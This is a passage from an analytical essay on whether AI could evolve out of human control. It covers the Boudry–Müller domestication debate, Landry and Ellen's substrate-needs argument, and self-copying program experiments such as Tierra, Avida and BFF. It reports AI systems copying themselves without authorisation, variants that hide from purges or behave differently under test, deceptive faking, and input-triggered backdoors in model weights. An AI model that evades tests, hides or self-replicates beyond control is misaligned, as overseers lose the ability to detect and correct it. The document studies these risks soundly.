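In animals, the loss of control can be partial. Many biologists consider house cats only partly domesticated because most choose their own mates. Dependence on people is also an unreliable safeguard. Domestication can leave animals and plants less able to thrive in nature, but *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of feral animals and plants, concludes that this doesn't always prevent a return to the wild.

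Boudry and Friederich think that highly intelligent AI might avoid blind evolution even after escaping human control, because it could plan its own development. This should not reassure people much, since the AI would be in charge of that development. Their argument is narrower than a general case that AI is safe, and it leaves aside instrumental convergence, the idea that some aims, such as staying switched on, help with almost any goal. *Instrumental succession* traces this idea to Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom. If the idea is right, an AI could seek power without having evolved to do so.

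### Breeding for intelligence

Müller and colleagues renewed the warning in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026. They wrote about "evolvable AI", meaning systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, quotes their objections to the domestication comparison and answers them one by one. In July the journal published a shorter version of his answers with a reply by Müller and colleagues, to which Boudry then responded.

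The two sides agree on more than the distinction between breeder and ecosystem settings. Müller and colleagues do not claim that AI already evolves in the wild. They argue that AI development is moving in that direction, and that evolving AI could become dangerous long before it matches human intelligence.

Their main objection is that AI developers select for greater cognitive ability, which is what lets people control animals. Farmers, by contrast, breed animals for traits such as coat colour or milk, which don't affect how easily people can control them. Boudry replies that greater ability doesn't bring a desire to dominate. For example, chess programs now far outplay every human but are no harder to control.

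Müller and colleagues expect that more capable variants will tend to be harder to control. Boudry doesn't, and neither side offers a measurement of this correlation. If it exists, selecting for capability will reduce control, even if nobody wants that. Chess programs are weak evidence that capable systems stay controllable, because their skill is useless away from the board, while an agent that writes software could use its skill to get around its restrictions. But dogs show that breeders can select for obedience as well as usefulness.

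### Many breeders

Anyone can download, modify and share an open-weight model, whose developer has published its weights. Müller and colleagues argue that users, hobbyists and competitors influence which versions spread, so the process resembles ecology more than animal breeding. Even if the original developer selects for docility, a social media platform may favour versions that hold people's attention, and criminals may favour versions that evade filters.

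Boudry answers that domestication has usually involved many breeders. Thousands of people, each with their own preferences, produced medieval crops and dog breeds without any central plan. He thinks diverse preferences should make it less likely that one type, such as a selfish AI, takes over everywhere. If some people breed AI to be addictive, the harm comes from their intentions, as it does when tobacco companies design cigarettes to be addictive.

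Boudry is right that different preferences can cancel out. If half of all users reward bluntness and half reward tact, neither style has to take over. But users who want different things can still favor the same trait without intending to. Suppose owners remove 4 percent of ordinary agents each month but only 2 percent of agents that are awkward to remove, and they copy both kinds of surviving agent equally often. The odds that an agent is awkward to remove then grow by about 2 percent a month. Their share would rise from 10 to 50 percent in about nine years, even if every owner preferred agents that were easy to remove.

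This example falls between deliberate breeding and evolution in the wild. Darwin used the term "unconscious selection" for another intermediate case, in which people change a breed by favouring certain animals without planning to alter it. Boudry mentions that breeders often acted unconsciously, but he counts the result as domestication. That makes domestication a weaker safeguard than it first appears, because people can control every act of copying and still spread a trait they don't want.

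### Failures too rare to find

Developers can select against a fault only if they can detect it. In their reply, Müller and colleagues base part of their argument on the limits of judging AI by its outward behaviour, and the arithmetic supports them. To show with 95 percent confidence that a model fails in fewer than one in a million conversations, a developer would need about three million representative test conversations with no failures. At a rate of one in a million, a model that has 100 million conversations a day would still fail about 100 times a day.

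In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts that the problem is real but points out that it isn't new. Breeders judged dogs by their appearance and behaviour for thousands of years without knowing anything about their genetics. The comparison is less reassuring because a developer can put thousands of copies of a model with the same hidden fault into service in a day, while a dog with a hidden fault is one animal whose puppies take months to arrive.

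### Deception and goals

A system that hid its faults would make testing harder still. Boudry and Friederich discuss an AI that understands how people select it and pretends to be obedient. They object that such an AI must already have selfish aims to conceal, so its deception can't explain where those aims came from. If natural selection were the cause, selfishness would have to build up over many generations without prompting developers to select against it.

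The objection works against deliberate plotting, but selection can also favour unplanned deception. In Lo and Zhao's model, heavy penalties for appearing self-directed could favour fakers, even though the fakers had no motives.

Boudry doubts that current language models deceive anyone in the biological sense. They learned from human writing, so they produce deceptive text where a human character would deceive, much as they produce declarations of love in a romance. He argues that real deception requires a feedback loop in which successful deceivers leave more copies. He sees no such loop for a deployed model, because its spread doesn't depend on deceiving anyone. If anything, he expects deception to reduce a model's success, because AI companies retrain models that show it. He also cites the policy analyst Will Rinehart, who argues that companies are competing to make their models better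 aligned with what people want.

The insurance firm is a counterexample to the claim about feedback. If a false warning about prices raises sales, the firm makes more copies of the prompt containing it because the warning misled customers. This can happen even if the underlying model has no goals. Better scores on alignment tests are also ambiguous evidence, because selection for high scores would favour both safe models and models that merely do well on the tests.

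Müller and colleagues worry more about what deception lets AI agents do than about where it comes from. They argue that deception gives agents leverage over people, whether it evolved or emerged in training. Agents could use that leverage to gain new abilities, including the ability to reproduce with inherited variation.

Boudry traces much of the disagreement to the word "goal". He contrasts evolved animals, which have lasting drives, a coherent sense of self and a strong impulse to stay alive, with programmed systems, which have narrow, task-specific targets. A language model, he says, does nothing until someone gives it input. He adds, following the engineer Eric Drexler, that many AI systems are loose collections of specialised models with no single, lasting entity that could have drives.

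That description suits a chatbot better than an agent that runs continuously and keeps its own memory. It also matters less for evolution than for scenarios in which AIs scheme, because selection can act on a prompt or a piece of code without any unified agent behind it. Boudry himself notes that a virus can cause havoc without wanting to. Drives would matter more if an AI had to make long-term plans to seize power.

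### Why imperfect containment could backfire

Müller and colleagues warn that attempts to contain evolving AI could make it harder to contain. Antibiotics kill susceptible bacteria and spare resistant ones, so widespread use makes resistance more common. In the same way, any imperfect control would favour AI systems that can evade it.

Suppose defenders try to delete a program that copies itself across the internet. Each purge removes 99 percent of ordinary copies but only half the copies of a variant that hides better. At first, one copy in 10,000 is the hiding variant. Between purges, the population recovers, and both kinds copy themselves equally fast.

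| Purge | Hiding copies just before | Copies removed |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.01 percent | 99 percent |
| Second | 0.5 percent | 99 percent |
| Third | 20 percent | 89 percent |
| Fourth | 93 percent | 54 percent |

The first two purges look equally successful, although the second leaves a population in which a fifth of the copies can hide.

This result requires that copies differ in their ability to hide and pass that ability on. If all copies were identical, every purge would remove 99 percent of them. TechRadar's *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'* therefore overstates the risk when it reports that any imperfect attempt to control AI reproduction will select for escape. An early purge could also wipe out a small population before a hiding variant arises.

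According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the authors' remedy is for people to keep absolute, centralised control over the reproduction of AI systems. The authors don't make clear how this could apply to open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

Boudry accepts the argument about resistance and agrees that feral AI would probably be very hard to eliminate. But he expects a lasting arms race, like the one against computer viruses, rather than a catastrophe. Parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and he expects obedient AI to help people hunt down the feral kind.

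Computer viruses are an imperfect precedent because Boudry and Friederich themselves classify most of them as a marginal case of evolution, in which programs copy themselves without mutating. The precedent of parasites would be less reassuring if AI could maintain itself without people, because parasites need their hosts. Boudry also notes the exception of early humans, who drove several large animal species to extinction. He thinks feral AI would be different because it would face competition from domesticated AI, but that assumes the defenders' AI is capable and trustworthy.

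### How soon, and how much caution

Müller and colleagues think the ecosystem setting could arrive soon. They cite tests in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions and exploited security flaws to make unauthorised copies. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce these abilities, but argue that the abilities could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin.

Boudry thinks self-preserving drives would take far longer to evolve. He writes of thousands of generations of blind selection in one essay and millions in another. A million generations take less than two years at one a minute, but 250,000 years at one every three months. Traits whose benefits appear slowly can't evolve at the faster pace. If a lie helps only when a customer renews a policy a year later, selection can't favour it within minutes.

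In their original paper, Müller and colleagues asked whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment", a reference to the outbreak of COVID-19. Boudry objected that the virus came from a lineage with a very long history of selection in wild animals, whereas AI has always been domesticated. Müller and colleagues replied that they had meant that scientists already knew the possible routes by which new animal diseases reach humans, and that stricter regulation could have restricted them. Boudry doubts that anyone had mapped every route, since many epidemiologists expected the next pandemic to be influenza.

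Their policy dispute is about how to act under uncertainty. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle from the 1992 Rio Declaration, which holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Because some experts think human society could collapse, they want governments to plan for the worst outcome in the range of expert opinion. They also point to the "converging intuition" of Hendrycks and their own team. This is weaker support than two independent judgements would be, because they cite Hendrycks to support their own argument about testing.

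Boudry replies that caution can also do harm. He blames the precautionary principle for needless deaths from air pollution in countries that rejected nuclear power, and for blindness that genetically modified rice could have prevented. He accepts that a risk of permanent catastrophe might justify a special rule, and supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents into the wild. Neither side says exactly where breeding ends and wild evolution begins. Rana and Singh propose thresholds to mark this boundary.

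### Disputes about words and disputes about facts

Whether breeding counts as natural selection is mostly a question of words. The philosopher Robert Brandon, quoted in *The causes of COVID-19*, calls artificial selection one type of natural selection. Boudry and Friederich agree that the label is a matter of wording, as long as nobody changes its meaning halfway through an argument.

The word "selfish" causes similar trouble. By Hendrycks's definition, the insurance firm's price warning is selfish because it spreads at the customers' expense. Boudry and Friederich would call it a tool of the firm's greed. Both descriptions lead to the same prediction, that the warning will spread if it raises sales.

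The parties also disagree about facts that researchers could investigate:

- Do variants that harm people leave more copies than variants that help them, under the market pressures and safety rules that AI companies actually face? Hendrycks expects so, while Boudry and Friederich think nobody has made a convincing case. Records of which variants people copied, and what those variants did, would be relevant evidence.
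- Does selecting for capability also make AI harder to control? Researchers could compare related models that differ in capability but have had similar safety training.
- How often do harmful variants pass safety tests? Developers could plant known faults in some models and count how many of them the testers find.
- Can AI systems keep copying themselves outside human control for many generations, with inherited differences that affect their survival? A single successful copy would show that escape is possible, but not that a population could persist and adapt.

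## Theoretical arguments: the long-run evolution of self-sustaining machines

Hendrycks and his critics disagree about AI systems that people build, buy and copy. Forrest Landry, a systems theorist, and Remmelt Ellen, a writer on AI safety whom Landry mentors, ask what would happen to machinery that no longer needed people. They conclude that it would eventually make the Earth uninhabitable for humans, even if it started with good goals. They call this process substrate-needs convergence. A substrate is the physical material something is made of, such as silicon and metal for machines or organic molecules for living things.

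In *Deconfusing 'AI' and 'evolution'* (2025), Ellen limits the argument to "fully autonomous" AI, meaning hardware that keeps learning and can sustain itself without humans or other living things. Because every part wears out, such a system would have to run its own mines, refineries, chip factories and power stations. Ellen doesn't expect this within the next few years, and cites Igor Krawczuk's argument that companies may never build it because the supply chains would cost too much and human workers are more adaptable.

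### From worn-out parts to an uninhabitable planet

Ellen first set out the argument in *The Control Problem* (2023), crediting its technical content to Landry. It has four main steps:

1. The parts of a self-sustaining system affect their surroundings in more ways than any controller can track.
2. Some of these effects help the parts that cause them to last longer or leave more copies.
3. Those parts become more common, and so do their effects.
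4. Machines and living things need different conditions, so the surroundings come to suit machines and eventually kill people.

Suppose a self-sustaining system makes cooling pumps in two designs, A and B. Design B lasts longer because its coolant protects the seals, but the coolant slowly leaks and is poisonous to people, though harmless to machines. The system records pump failures and replaces broken pumps with whichever design has the better record. Design B therefore spreads, and more poison leaks out, even though the system has no goal of harming anyone.

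Ellen's main example of conflicting needs is temperature. Chip-making requires heat above 1,400 °C, and chips compute best when very cold, while people need something close to room temperature. This alone proves little, since people already live near chip factories. Ellen accepts that machines could control temperature locally, but expects them to need countless other conditions that they couldn't control. The conflict therefore depends on how far the machinery expands. In *What if Alignment Is Not Enough?* (2024), a summary of the argument, Will Petillo adds that people have a reason to limit the damage they do to nature because they depend on it, and that self-sustaining machines would lack this reason.

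### Selection without a plan

Instrumental convergence also predicts that AI would gather resources, but as a result of planning. An AI might build more computers because it has worked out that they would help it reach its goal. In the pump example, no person or machine plans the outcome, so design B would still spread even if a designer removed every dangerous goal from the system.

Petillo therefore adds a requirement to the usual ones for safe AI. A system must start out with acceptable goals and also remain safe as it grows and rebuilds itself. Ellen considers Hendrycks's prediction of selfish AI roughly right, but thinks selection would also act on the parts inside a single AI.

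### Why the change could be hidden

Ellen uses "code" more broadly than programmers do, to include any stable physical arrangement that can affect the world and carry over into new machinery. Examples include the layout of a circuit and the setup of a factory robot. A system could log what its software learns, but it would have no record of most of the small physical differences that make some machines outlast others.

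Many of those differences could not evolve, because new machines wouldn't inherit them. A flaw may happen to make a chip last longer, but the factory makes the next chip from the same design file, without the flaw. A robot arm that assembles other robot arms is more likely to pass on a difference. If it sits a millimetre too far to the left, it may build the same offset into its successors.

Safety controls could also help hide the change by sparing the variants whose harm they can't detect, as in the earlier example of repeated purges. Ellen compares such variants to *Toxoplasma*, a parasite that makes infected rats lose their fear of the smell of cats. A cat that eats the rat becomes the parasite's next host. The rat is far more capable than the parasite but never detects what is steering it. Ellen adds that the comparison is incomplete, because a harmful variant could benefit the machinery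 that carries it, and the machinery would then gain nothing by removing it.

### How fast could it happen?

Life took more than three billion years to produce a species that could wipe itself out. Ellen expects machines to change much faster, because software copies itself in milliseconds and factories could build hardware in weeks. The first self-sustaining machines would also start with abilities taken from human data and engineering. Ellen reports Landry's estimate that selection would cause extinction across whole ecosystems in less than 500 years.

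Ellen gives no calculation of selection rates to support this figure, and describes such calculations as ["above my paygrade"](*Deconfusing 'AI' and 'evolution'*).

The only numerical trend offered in support is the growth of energy use. If it continued, waste heat would make the Earth's surface hot enough to melt lead in under 400 years. This would require growth of roughly 3 percent a year for that whole period, and the heat would be the same whether or not any machine evolved.

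Fast copying of software doesn't settle the matter either, because hardware can still evolve slowly. If pumps last five years and their number stays constant, a generation lasts about five years, even if a factory can build a pump in a week. Ellen quotes a formula from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, by which a variant with a 3 percent advantage needs about 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000. For these pumps, that is more than 3,800 years. Ellen objects that real advantages vary with circumstances, which is true, but this variation doesn't necessarily shorten the time, though it does make it harder to predict.

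*The Control Problem* also contains the stronger claim that the chance of human extinction approaches certainty in the long run. A commenter on Petillo's summary replied that everything possible happens in infinite time. A constant risk of one in a million per year would make extinction certain eventually, but the chance over 500 years would be only 0.05 percent. If the risk started at that level and halved every century, the total chance over all future time would be about 0.02 percent. Petillo answered that the argument doesn't rely on infinite time, but without a rate nobody can tell which of these cases applies.

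### Tracking every effect and preventing a trend

Ellen divides control into five steps: detecting what is happening, modelling it, simulating what will follow, comparing the result with a standard, and correcting it. Sensors miss things, models simplify, and small errors can grow, so some effects escape control at every step.

A controller might still be able to prevent a harmful trend without tracking every detail of the system. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 °C without tracking individual air molecules because it measures and responds to their average effect. Petillo contrasts a gas, whose pressure is predictable because the motions of its molecules average out, with three bodies orbiting one another, where tiny errors in measuring their positions can grow until a long-range forecast is useless.

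Even then, frequent correction can make up for poor forecasts. Spacecraft navigators don't need a perfect prediction at launch because they adjust the probe's course along the way. Similarly, the controller in the pump example could test the air for poisons and stop making any pump that leaks them, without having to foresee that design B will spread. This would fail if the controller didn't know what to test for, if the harm appeared only years later, or if the system could no longer run without design B. Ellen emphasises that it is hard to define what counts as an error. But anything that threatened all humans would show up in their health, so the main danger would be finding out too late.

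### Can other pressures outweigh selection?

Ellen argues that denying that such machinery would evolve requires assuming that none of its quadrillions of variants ever has an advantage. This argument may show that some selection would occur, but the conclusion requires selection to accumulate in one direction. Yudkowsky's *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007) uses the Price equation to make this distinction. According to a summary of the essay, large cumulative effects require substantial variation, a lasting correlation between the trait and fitness, accurate inheritance and frequent births.

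A controller can also cancel a harmful variant's advantage without catching every copy. If the variant leaves 3 percent more copies per generation than its rivals, removing 3 percent of its copies each generation is enough to keep its share from growing. But the controller cannot remove copies of a variant it never recognises, so the outcome depends on how often variants arise that are harmful, advantageous and unrecognisable.

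In the comments on *The Control Problem*, Mitchell Porter gave India's sacred cows as an example of lasting restraint. Most Hindus don't eat cattle, although they could. Porter suggested that a machine civilisation might have a similar taboo against exploiting the Earth, backed by many safeguards that would all have to fail at once.

Ellen replied that Hinduism is only about 4,000 years old, which is short on an evolutionary time scale. But a taboo that lasted 4,000 years would have lasted eight times as long as Landry's estimated limit of 500 years. Ellen's better reply is that nearly every machine would have to show restraint, because any group that didn't could keep growing. Even so, the restrained machines might be able to stop the others.

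Ellen accepts that backups work well in aircraft, where the software stays largely the same, but doubts that they would work in machinery that keeps redesigning itself. Another defender cites the Boeing airliner that lost a door panel in flight, even though two earlier crashes had given the company strong reason to improve its checks. The case shows that small mistakes can combine to defeat safeguards, but not that they must keep accumulating, because inspectors can look for the same fault in other aircraft and fix it.

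### One system or many competitors?

Natural selection needs a population, so several commenters asked how it could act on a single, coordinated AI with no rivals. Ellen answers that any such AI would itself be a population of parts, which hold different code and wear out at different rates. Parts of a larger whole can compete, as when cancer cells multiply at the expense of the body, although the immune system suppresses many of them.

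Immune systems evolved because they helped animals survive and reproduce. Ellen argues that safeguards built to protect people would hinder machines' survival and reproduction by limiting their growth, so selection would remove the safeguards. But selection can remove a safeguard only if machines without it exist and leave more copies. That is easy to imagine among many independent systems. In a single system that makes every part from centrally approved designs, the safeguard would first have to fail somewhere, and the faulty part would then have to be copied despite the approval process.

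A single system that ran the whole planet would still have a serious weakness, because no other system could replace it if it failed. When an animal dies of cancer, by contrast, the rest of its species usually survives.

### Digital error correction

Evolution also requires variation, and computers can keep copying errors extremely rare. One method is majority voting. The system stores three copies of every bit, and each copy has a small probability p of flipping between checks. At each check, a program resets all three copies to the majority value. The result is wrong only if at least two copies have flipped, so its probability is

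3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³ ≈ 3p²

The system can vote again among three such groups, which takes nine copies and reduces the error rate to about 3 × (3p²)² = 27p⁴. For a file of 10 trillion bits, with p equal to one in a million, the results are:

| Copies of each bit | Chance that a bit is wrong after a check | Wrong bits expected in the file |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in a million | 10 million |
| 3 | 3 in a trillion | 30 |
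| 9 | 2.7 in 10²³ | 0.00000000027 |

With nine copies checked daily, one wrong bit would go uncorrected about every ten million years, assuming the copies fail independently. If a bug in the checking program flips all the copies of a bit with a probability of one in a billion, that bug determines the error rate, however many copies there are.

Voting also misses several kinds of change that matter more to Ellen's argument than random errors do:

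- Learned changes: when a system updates its own code, it writes the new version to every copy, so the vote is unanimous.
- New circumstances: identical code can behave differently when it receives unfamiliar input. Ellen notes that an attacker can hide harmful behaviour in a model's weights so that only a particular input triggers it.
- Physical changes: a worn sensor or a misaligned robot arm can alter what a system does while its stored code stays the same.

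Error correction can therefore stop evolution in code that is meant to stay fixed, but not in a system that has to keep learning. A commenter on Ellen's essay proposed an unchangeable core that holds the goals and controls adaptable machinery. Ellen's essay argues that any controller would have to keep learning to keep up with the machinery, so it would need a controller of its own, and so on without end.

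This doesn't rule out keeping part of the controller fixed, since a system can update its beliefs about the world without changing its goals. A harder problem is whether a stored goal, such as keeping people healthy, would keep its meaning as the system's understanding of health changed. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman are more optimistic about stability, arguing in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that advanced AI could make it feasible to preserve a set of goals exactly and pursue them for millions of years or more.

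### What experiments could test and what needs a proof

Engineers could test the claim about hardware in a highly automated factory by measuring which differences between machines carry over to the machines they build. Researchers could also simulate self-copying parts under a controller that detects only some of their effects, and count how often harmful variants get past it. Whether machine industry can coexist with people at a given scale depends on measurable things such as heat, land use and pollution.

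The rest of the argument depends on a claim about the limits of control. In Petillo's version, an AI would need more control to preserve its goals than is available to "any system of any type". This claim needs a proof because experiments could not establish it: however many controllers failed, a better one might succeed. Petillo leaves the proof out, and *The Control Problem* contains no formal reasoning. When a reader asked for a link to the proof, a defender asked whether readers would recognise one and appealed for patience.

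Known limits on computation don't by themselves provide the missing proof. No single method can determine for every program whether it will eventually stop, yet programmers can prove that particular programs do. Landry and Ellen would have to show that every possible design for a self-sustaining system fails, which is much more than showing that no method of control works for all designs. Porter suggested that it would be easy to construct toy worlds in which control succeeds. One such world would refute the claim that control is impossible for any system of any type, and the claim's defenders would then have to identify what makes control impossible in the real world.

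## Experiments with self-copying computer programs

Since the early 1990s, researchers have built small artificial worlds of programs that copy themselves. An experimenter can stop such a world at any moment, read every program in it and trace each one's ancestors. Because the programs do the copying, rather than a person or a script as at the insurance firm, the method of copying can also evolve.

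### Parasites in Tierra

The ecologist Thomas Ray, in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, described Tierra, a simulated computer whose memory holds about 60,000 instructions. Each run starts with one 80-instruction program that Ray wrote by hand. This ancestor finds its own beginning and end, calculates its length, reserves a free block of memory and copies itself there one instruction at a time. It then releases the copy as an independent program and starts again.

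Tierra flips a random bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so roughly one copy in 12 to 31 contains a copying error. The programs take turns to run, so each gets limited processor time. When memory is nearly full, at about 375 programs, a routine called the reaper starts deleting programs, generally the oldest and the most error-prone. Programs that copy themselves in fewer steps therefore tend to leave more copies, even though nobody scores the programs.

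In Tierra, parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions executed. The ancestor program marks places in its code with short patterns, and a single flipped bit can turn the pattern at the start of its copying routine into the one that marks its end. A program with this mutation measures its length as 45 instructions and produces offspring that lack the copying routine. Tierra prevents programs from overwriting one another but lets them run each other's code, so these short offspring use a neighbour's copying routine. They also take less time to copy than their hosts.

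When hosts became scarce, few parasites were close enough to a copying routine to use it, and the reaper deleted those whose searches failed. The hosts then recovered, and the cycle began again.

Longer runs produced an arms race. Some programs of 79 instructions resisted the parasites, until a parasite of 51 instructions got around this. Other programs captured the parasites' processor time and used it to copy themselves, which drove the parasites extinct. Their descendants included programs that could reproduce only beside similar neighbours, and a cheater of 27 instructions then exploited this cooperation. This sequence took about a billion executed instructions. Ray did not program any of these strategies, though the parasites depended on his decision to let programs run each other's code.

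Selection also made copying more efficient. The ancestor needed 839 steps to make its first copy, while the shortest evolved program, at 22 instructions, needed 146. In other runs, programs stopped shrinking at 27 or 30 instructions. Repeated runs with the same settings differed only in their random numbers, so chance influenced how far selection shrank the programs.

### How complex abilities evolved in Avida

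Tierra inspired the physicist Christoph Adami to start work on a similar system, Avida, which he wanted to use for controlled experiments. According to *Digital Evolution*, a 2003 article, his team sometimes left it running overnight and found that a programming error had sent evolution in a strange direction.

Avida programs also copy themselves with errors, and each new program replaces another on a grid of fixed size. Avida's main addition is that programs can get extra processor time as a reward for performing logical operations on numbers that the environment supplies. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) used these rewards in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* to study how evolution produces an ability that requires many parts to work together.

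Each population started with 3,600 identical programs of 50 instructions, which could copy themselves but perform no logic. A program ran faster if it performed any of nine logic operations. The simplest doubled its speed, and the hardest, EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU compares two strings of 32 bits and marks the positions where they agree. The programs ran in Avida, which has only one built-in logic instruction, and a program has to combine at least five uses of it to perform EQU. Each run lasted about 16,000 generations at the original program's copying speed.

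| Operations rewarded | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| All nine | 23 of 50 |
| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 124 of 360 |
| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

The populations rewarded only for EQU failed to evolve it because there was no selection for simpler operations that could serve as building blocks. They tried about 21.5 million different programs on average, more than the 12.2 million tried by populations rewarded for every operation. No particular building block was essential, since EQU still evolved when any one or two of them went unrewarded.

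Lenski and colleagues traced one successful lineage mutation by mutation. EQU appeared at the 111th change to the program. Of those 111 changes, 45 raised fitness, 48 had no effect on it and 18 lowered it. The change just before EQU appeared left the program unable to perform a simpler operation and cut its fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that mutation in the first program that could perform EQU, the program lost that ability.

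Removing any one of 35 of the program's 60 instructions destroyed its ability to perform EQU. Nearly all of those 35 were in place before EQU appeared, but someone who watched only what the programs could do would have seen it arrive in a single step. An ability that appears suddenly can therefore have a long history of selection for other things. However, the researchers chose the rewards, so this part of Avida is closer to selective breeding than Tierra is.

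### Programs that behaved differently under test

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of experiments that went wrong. In one, Charles Ofria, a developer of Avida, wanted to stop programs from evolving to copy themselves faster so that he could study how they coped with harmful mutations. Whenever a program mutated, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it copied itself faster than its parent did.

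Copying rates stayed level at first and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test always supplied the same input numbers. The programs that had spread stopped copying when they received those numbers but otherwise copied quickly.

Suppose two mutants both copy 10 percent faster than their parent in the main population. One also copies faster in the test, so the system deletes it. The other happens to carry a mutation that stops it from copying when it receives the test's numbers, so the system keeps it and its descendants spread. This happens without either program being aware of a test or an experimenter. Programs that copy faster in the test are removed, and programs that copy faster in the main population leave more descendants, so selection favours inherited traits that speed up copying in the main population but not in the test.

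Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the main environment. This helped, but copying rates still rose, because programs evolved that performed the speed-boosting operations only some of the time. A program that did so half the time had a 50 percent chance of passing. Since the system tested programs only when they mutated, a mutant that passed by luck could then make unchanged copies that were not tested. Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each lineage in the main population and removing programs that copied themselves faster than their ancestors.

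This is a real case of the unplanned deception that Lo and Zhao's model predicted, but it is an anecdote without published rates. The conditions were also unusually favourable to deception, because the system tested every mutant in the same way over many generations. A company that tests a few models before release would select for such behaviour much more weakly.

### Self-copying programs from random bytes

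Both Tierra and Avida begin with a copier that somebody wrote. Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, asked whether copiers could arise without one. Their main experiment uses BFF, a minimal programming language in which only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions. It works as follows:

1. Fill a memory with 131,072 programs, each consisting of 64 random bytes.
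2. Pair the programs at random and join each pair end to end.
3. Run each joined program for up to 8,192 steps. Its instructions can overwrite any of its 128 bytes, including the instructions themselves.
4. Split each pair into two programs of 64 bytes and put them back.
5. Change a few bytes at random, and repeat.

No fitness function scores the programs to decide which ones to keep. The number of programs never changes, so a program can spread only by overwriting others. When a program that copies itself meets an ordinary one, it can overwrite it, leaving two copiers. If the number of copiers doubled every round, a single copier and its descendants would fill the whole memory in 17 rounds.

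Self-copying programs took over in 40 percent of 1,000 runs within 16,000 rounds. The researchers could not recognise these programs directly at the time, so they inferred takeovers from two signs.

The first was a compression measure that they call high-order entropy:

high-order entropy = entropy per byte − compressed size per byte

The measure is the memory's entropy minus its compressed size per byte, both in bits. Entropy measures how evenly the memory uses the different byte values, ignoring their order. Random bytes have an entropy of 8 bits, and no compressor can shrink them, so the difference is about zero. If copies of one 64-byte program fill the memory, and the program's bytes all have different values, the entropy is still 6 bits. But a compressor needs to store the program only once, so the compressed size per byte is close to zero and the measure rises to about 6. A sharp rise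 therefore indicates that the memory has filled with repeated material.

The second sign came from tracer tokens, which are unique labels attached to each byte and copied along with it. A run starts with about 8 million labels. Even without a takeover, accidental copying gradually reduces the number of distinct labels to about 3 million, which serves as a baseline. In a takeover, the number drops suddenly and a few labels dominate. The drop coincided with the rise in the compression measure, and the labels let the researchers trace one run's first copier back to about round 2,355.

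The researchers also investigated what produces the copiers. If copiers were usually present at the start by luck, they should take over quickly, but only 3 of 1,000 runs had a takeover within 128 rounds. When the researchers planted one handwritten copier in each run, it took over within 128 rounds 22 percent of the time. Even a program that can double its numbers every round usually fails to spread while it is rare, here partly because other programs overwrite it. Takeovers also occurred in about half of the runs without mutation. The researchers concluded that copiers arise mainly because programs rewrite themselves and one another, and much less through lucky starting bytes or random mutation.

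The result doesn't hold for every programming language. In a variant of Forth, self-copying programs took over within 1,000 rounds in nearly every run. In SUBLEQ, which has a single instruction, none appeared in billions of executions, although handwritten ones spread readily. The shortest one the researchers could write in SUBLEQ was 60 bytes, which may be too long to arise by chance. In *Self-replication and Computational Universality*, Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025) proved a more general limit by constructing a simulated world that can run any computation but supports only trivial self-copying.

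### The 2026 re-examination

For a takeover to happen, a copier has to appear and then spread. In July 2026, Knierim, Versari and colleagues, a team that includes two of the original researchers, separated these two events in *BFF* by using a direct detector for copiers. The detector runs a program beside random bytes, then runs whatever the program has written over those bytes beside fresh random bytes, and continues this way for five rounds. After nine such trials, it counts how many of the 64 byte positions agree in at least three trials. A program that scores 48 or more counts as a copier.

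The team then compared interacting programs with the simplest alternative, which is to generate programs at random and test each one.

| Source of the programs | Average number tested before the first copier |
|---|---|
| Programs interacting in pairs | 5 million |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes, in the proportions that interacting programs write shortly before a takeover | 1.7 million |
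| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instruction group | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps copying because, in this version of BFF, a program's bytes can set the positions where it reads and writes. Two positions 64 bytes apart are at the same place in each of the two joined programs, so a copier doesn't have to line up its read and write positions first.

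Interaction found copiers about six times faster than uniform random sampling, but the best random mix needed about a fiftieth as many programs as interaction did. People chose that mix using some knowledge of how copiers work. The mix that was half instructions required much less knowledge and still beat interaction by a factor of 11.

Generating whole new programs also changes far more bytes than interaction does, so Knierim and colleagues made the comparison fairer by changing only about one byte in a hundred each round, close to the rate in BFF. The two hand-chosen mixes still needed fewer programs than interaction, at 4.1 million and 990,000. The other two needed more, and uniform mutation needed 440 million. How well random search works therefore depends heavily on which bytes it draws.

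These results contradict the claim that interaction is an especially good way to find copiers. The 2024 experiments measured takeovers, which can't occur without interaction because an isolated program has nothing to overwrite. They therefore provided only weak evidence about what causes the first copier to appear. The main finding still stands that copiers can arise from random bytes and take over with no fitness function and no handwritten ancestor. Interaction can also produce copiers without any mutation, although it isn't the only way to produce them.

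The team also tested whether copiers form by combining smaller pieces that programs have already copied. They cancelled any interaction that built up pieces beyond a set limit. Copiers still appeared, only somewhat more slowly under the tightest limits that allowed copying, but they did not take over. A compression measure would have shown no takeover in these runs even though copiers were present. Anyone who looks for self-copying software only through its effect on a whole population could miss it in the same way.

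### When copying and problem-solving evolve together

In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, also from July 2026, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues rewarded random programs for doing something besides copying themselves. They used 524,288 programs of 32 bytes each, written in the instruction set of the Z80, a real processor, and divided them among 32 separate grids. Each grid had its own arithmetic task, such as computing n² + n from an input n.

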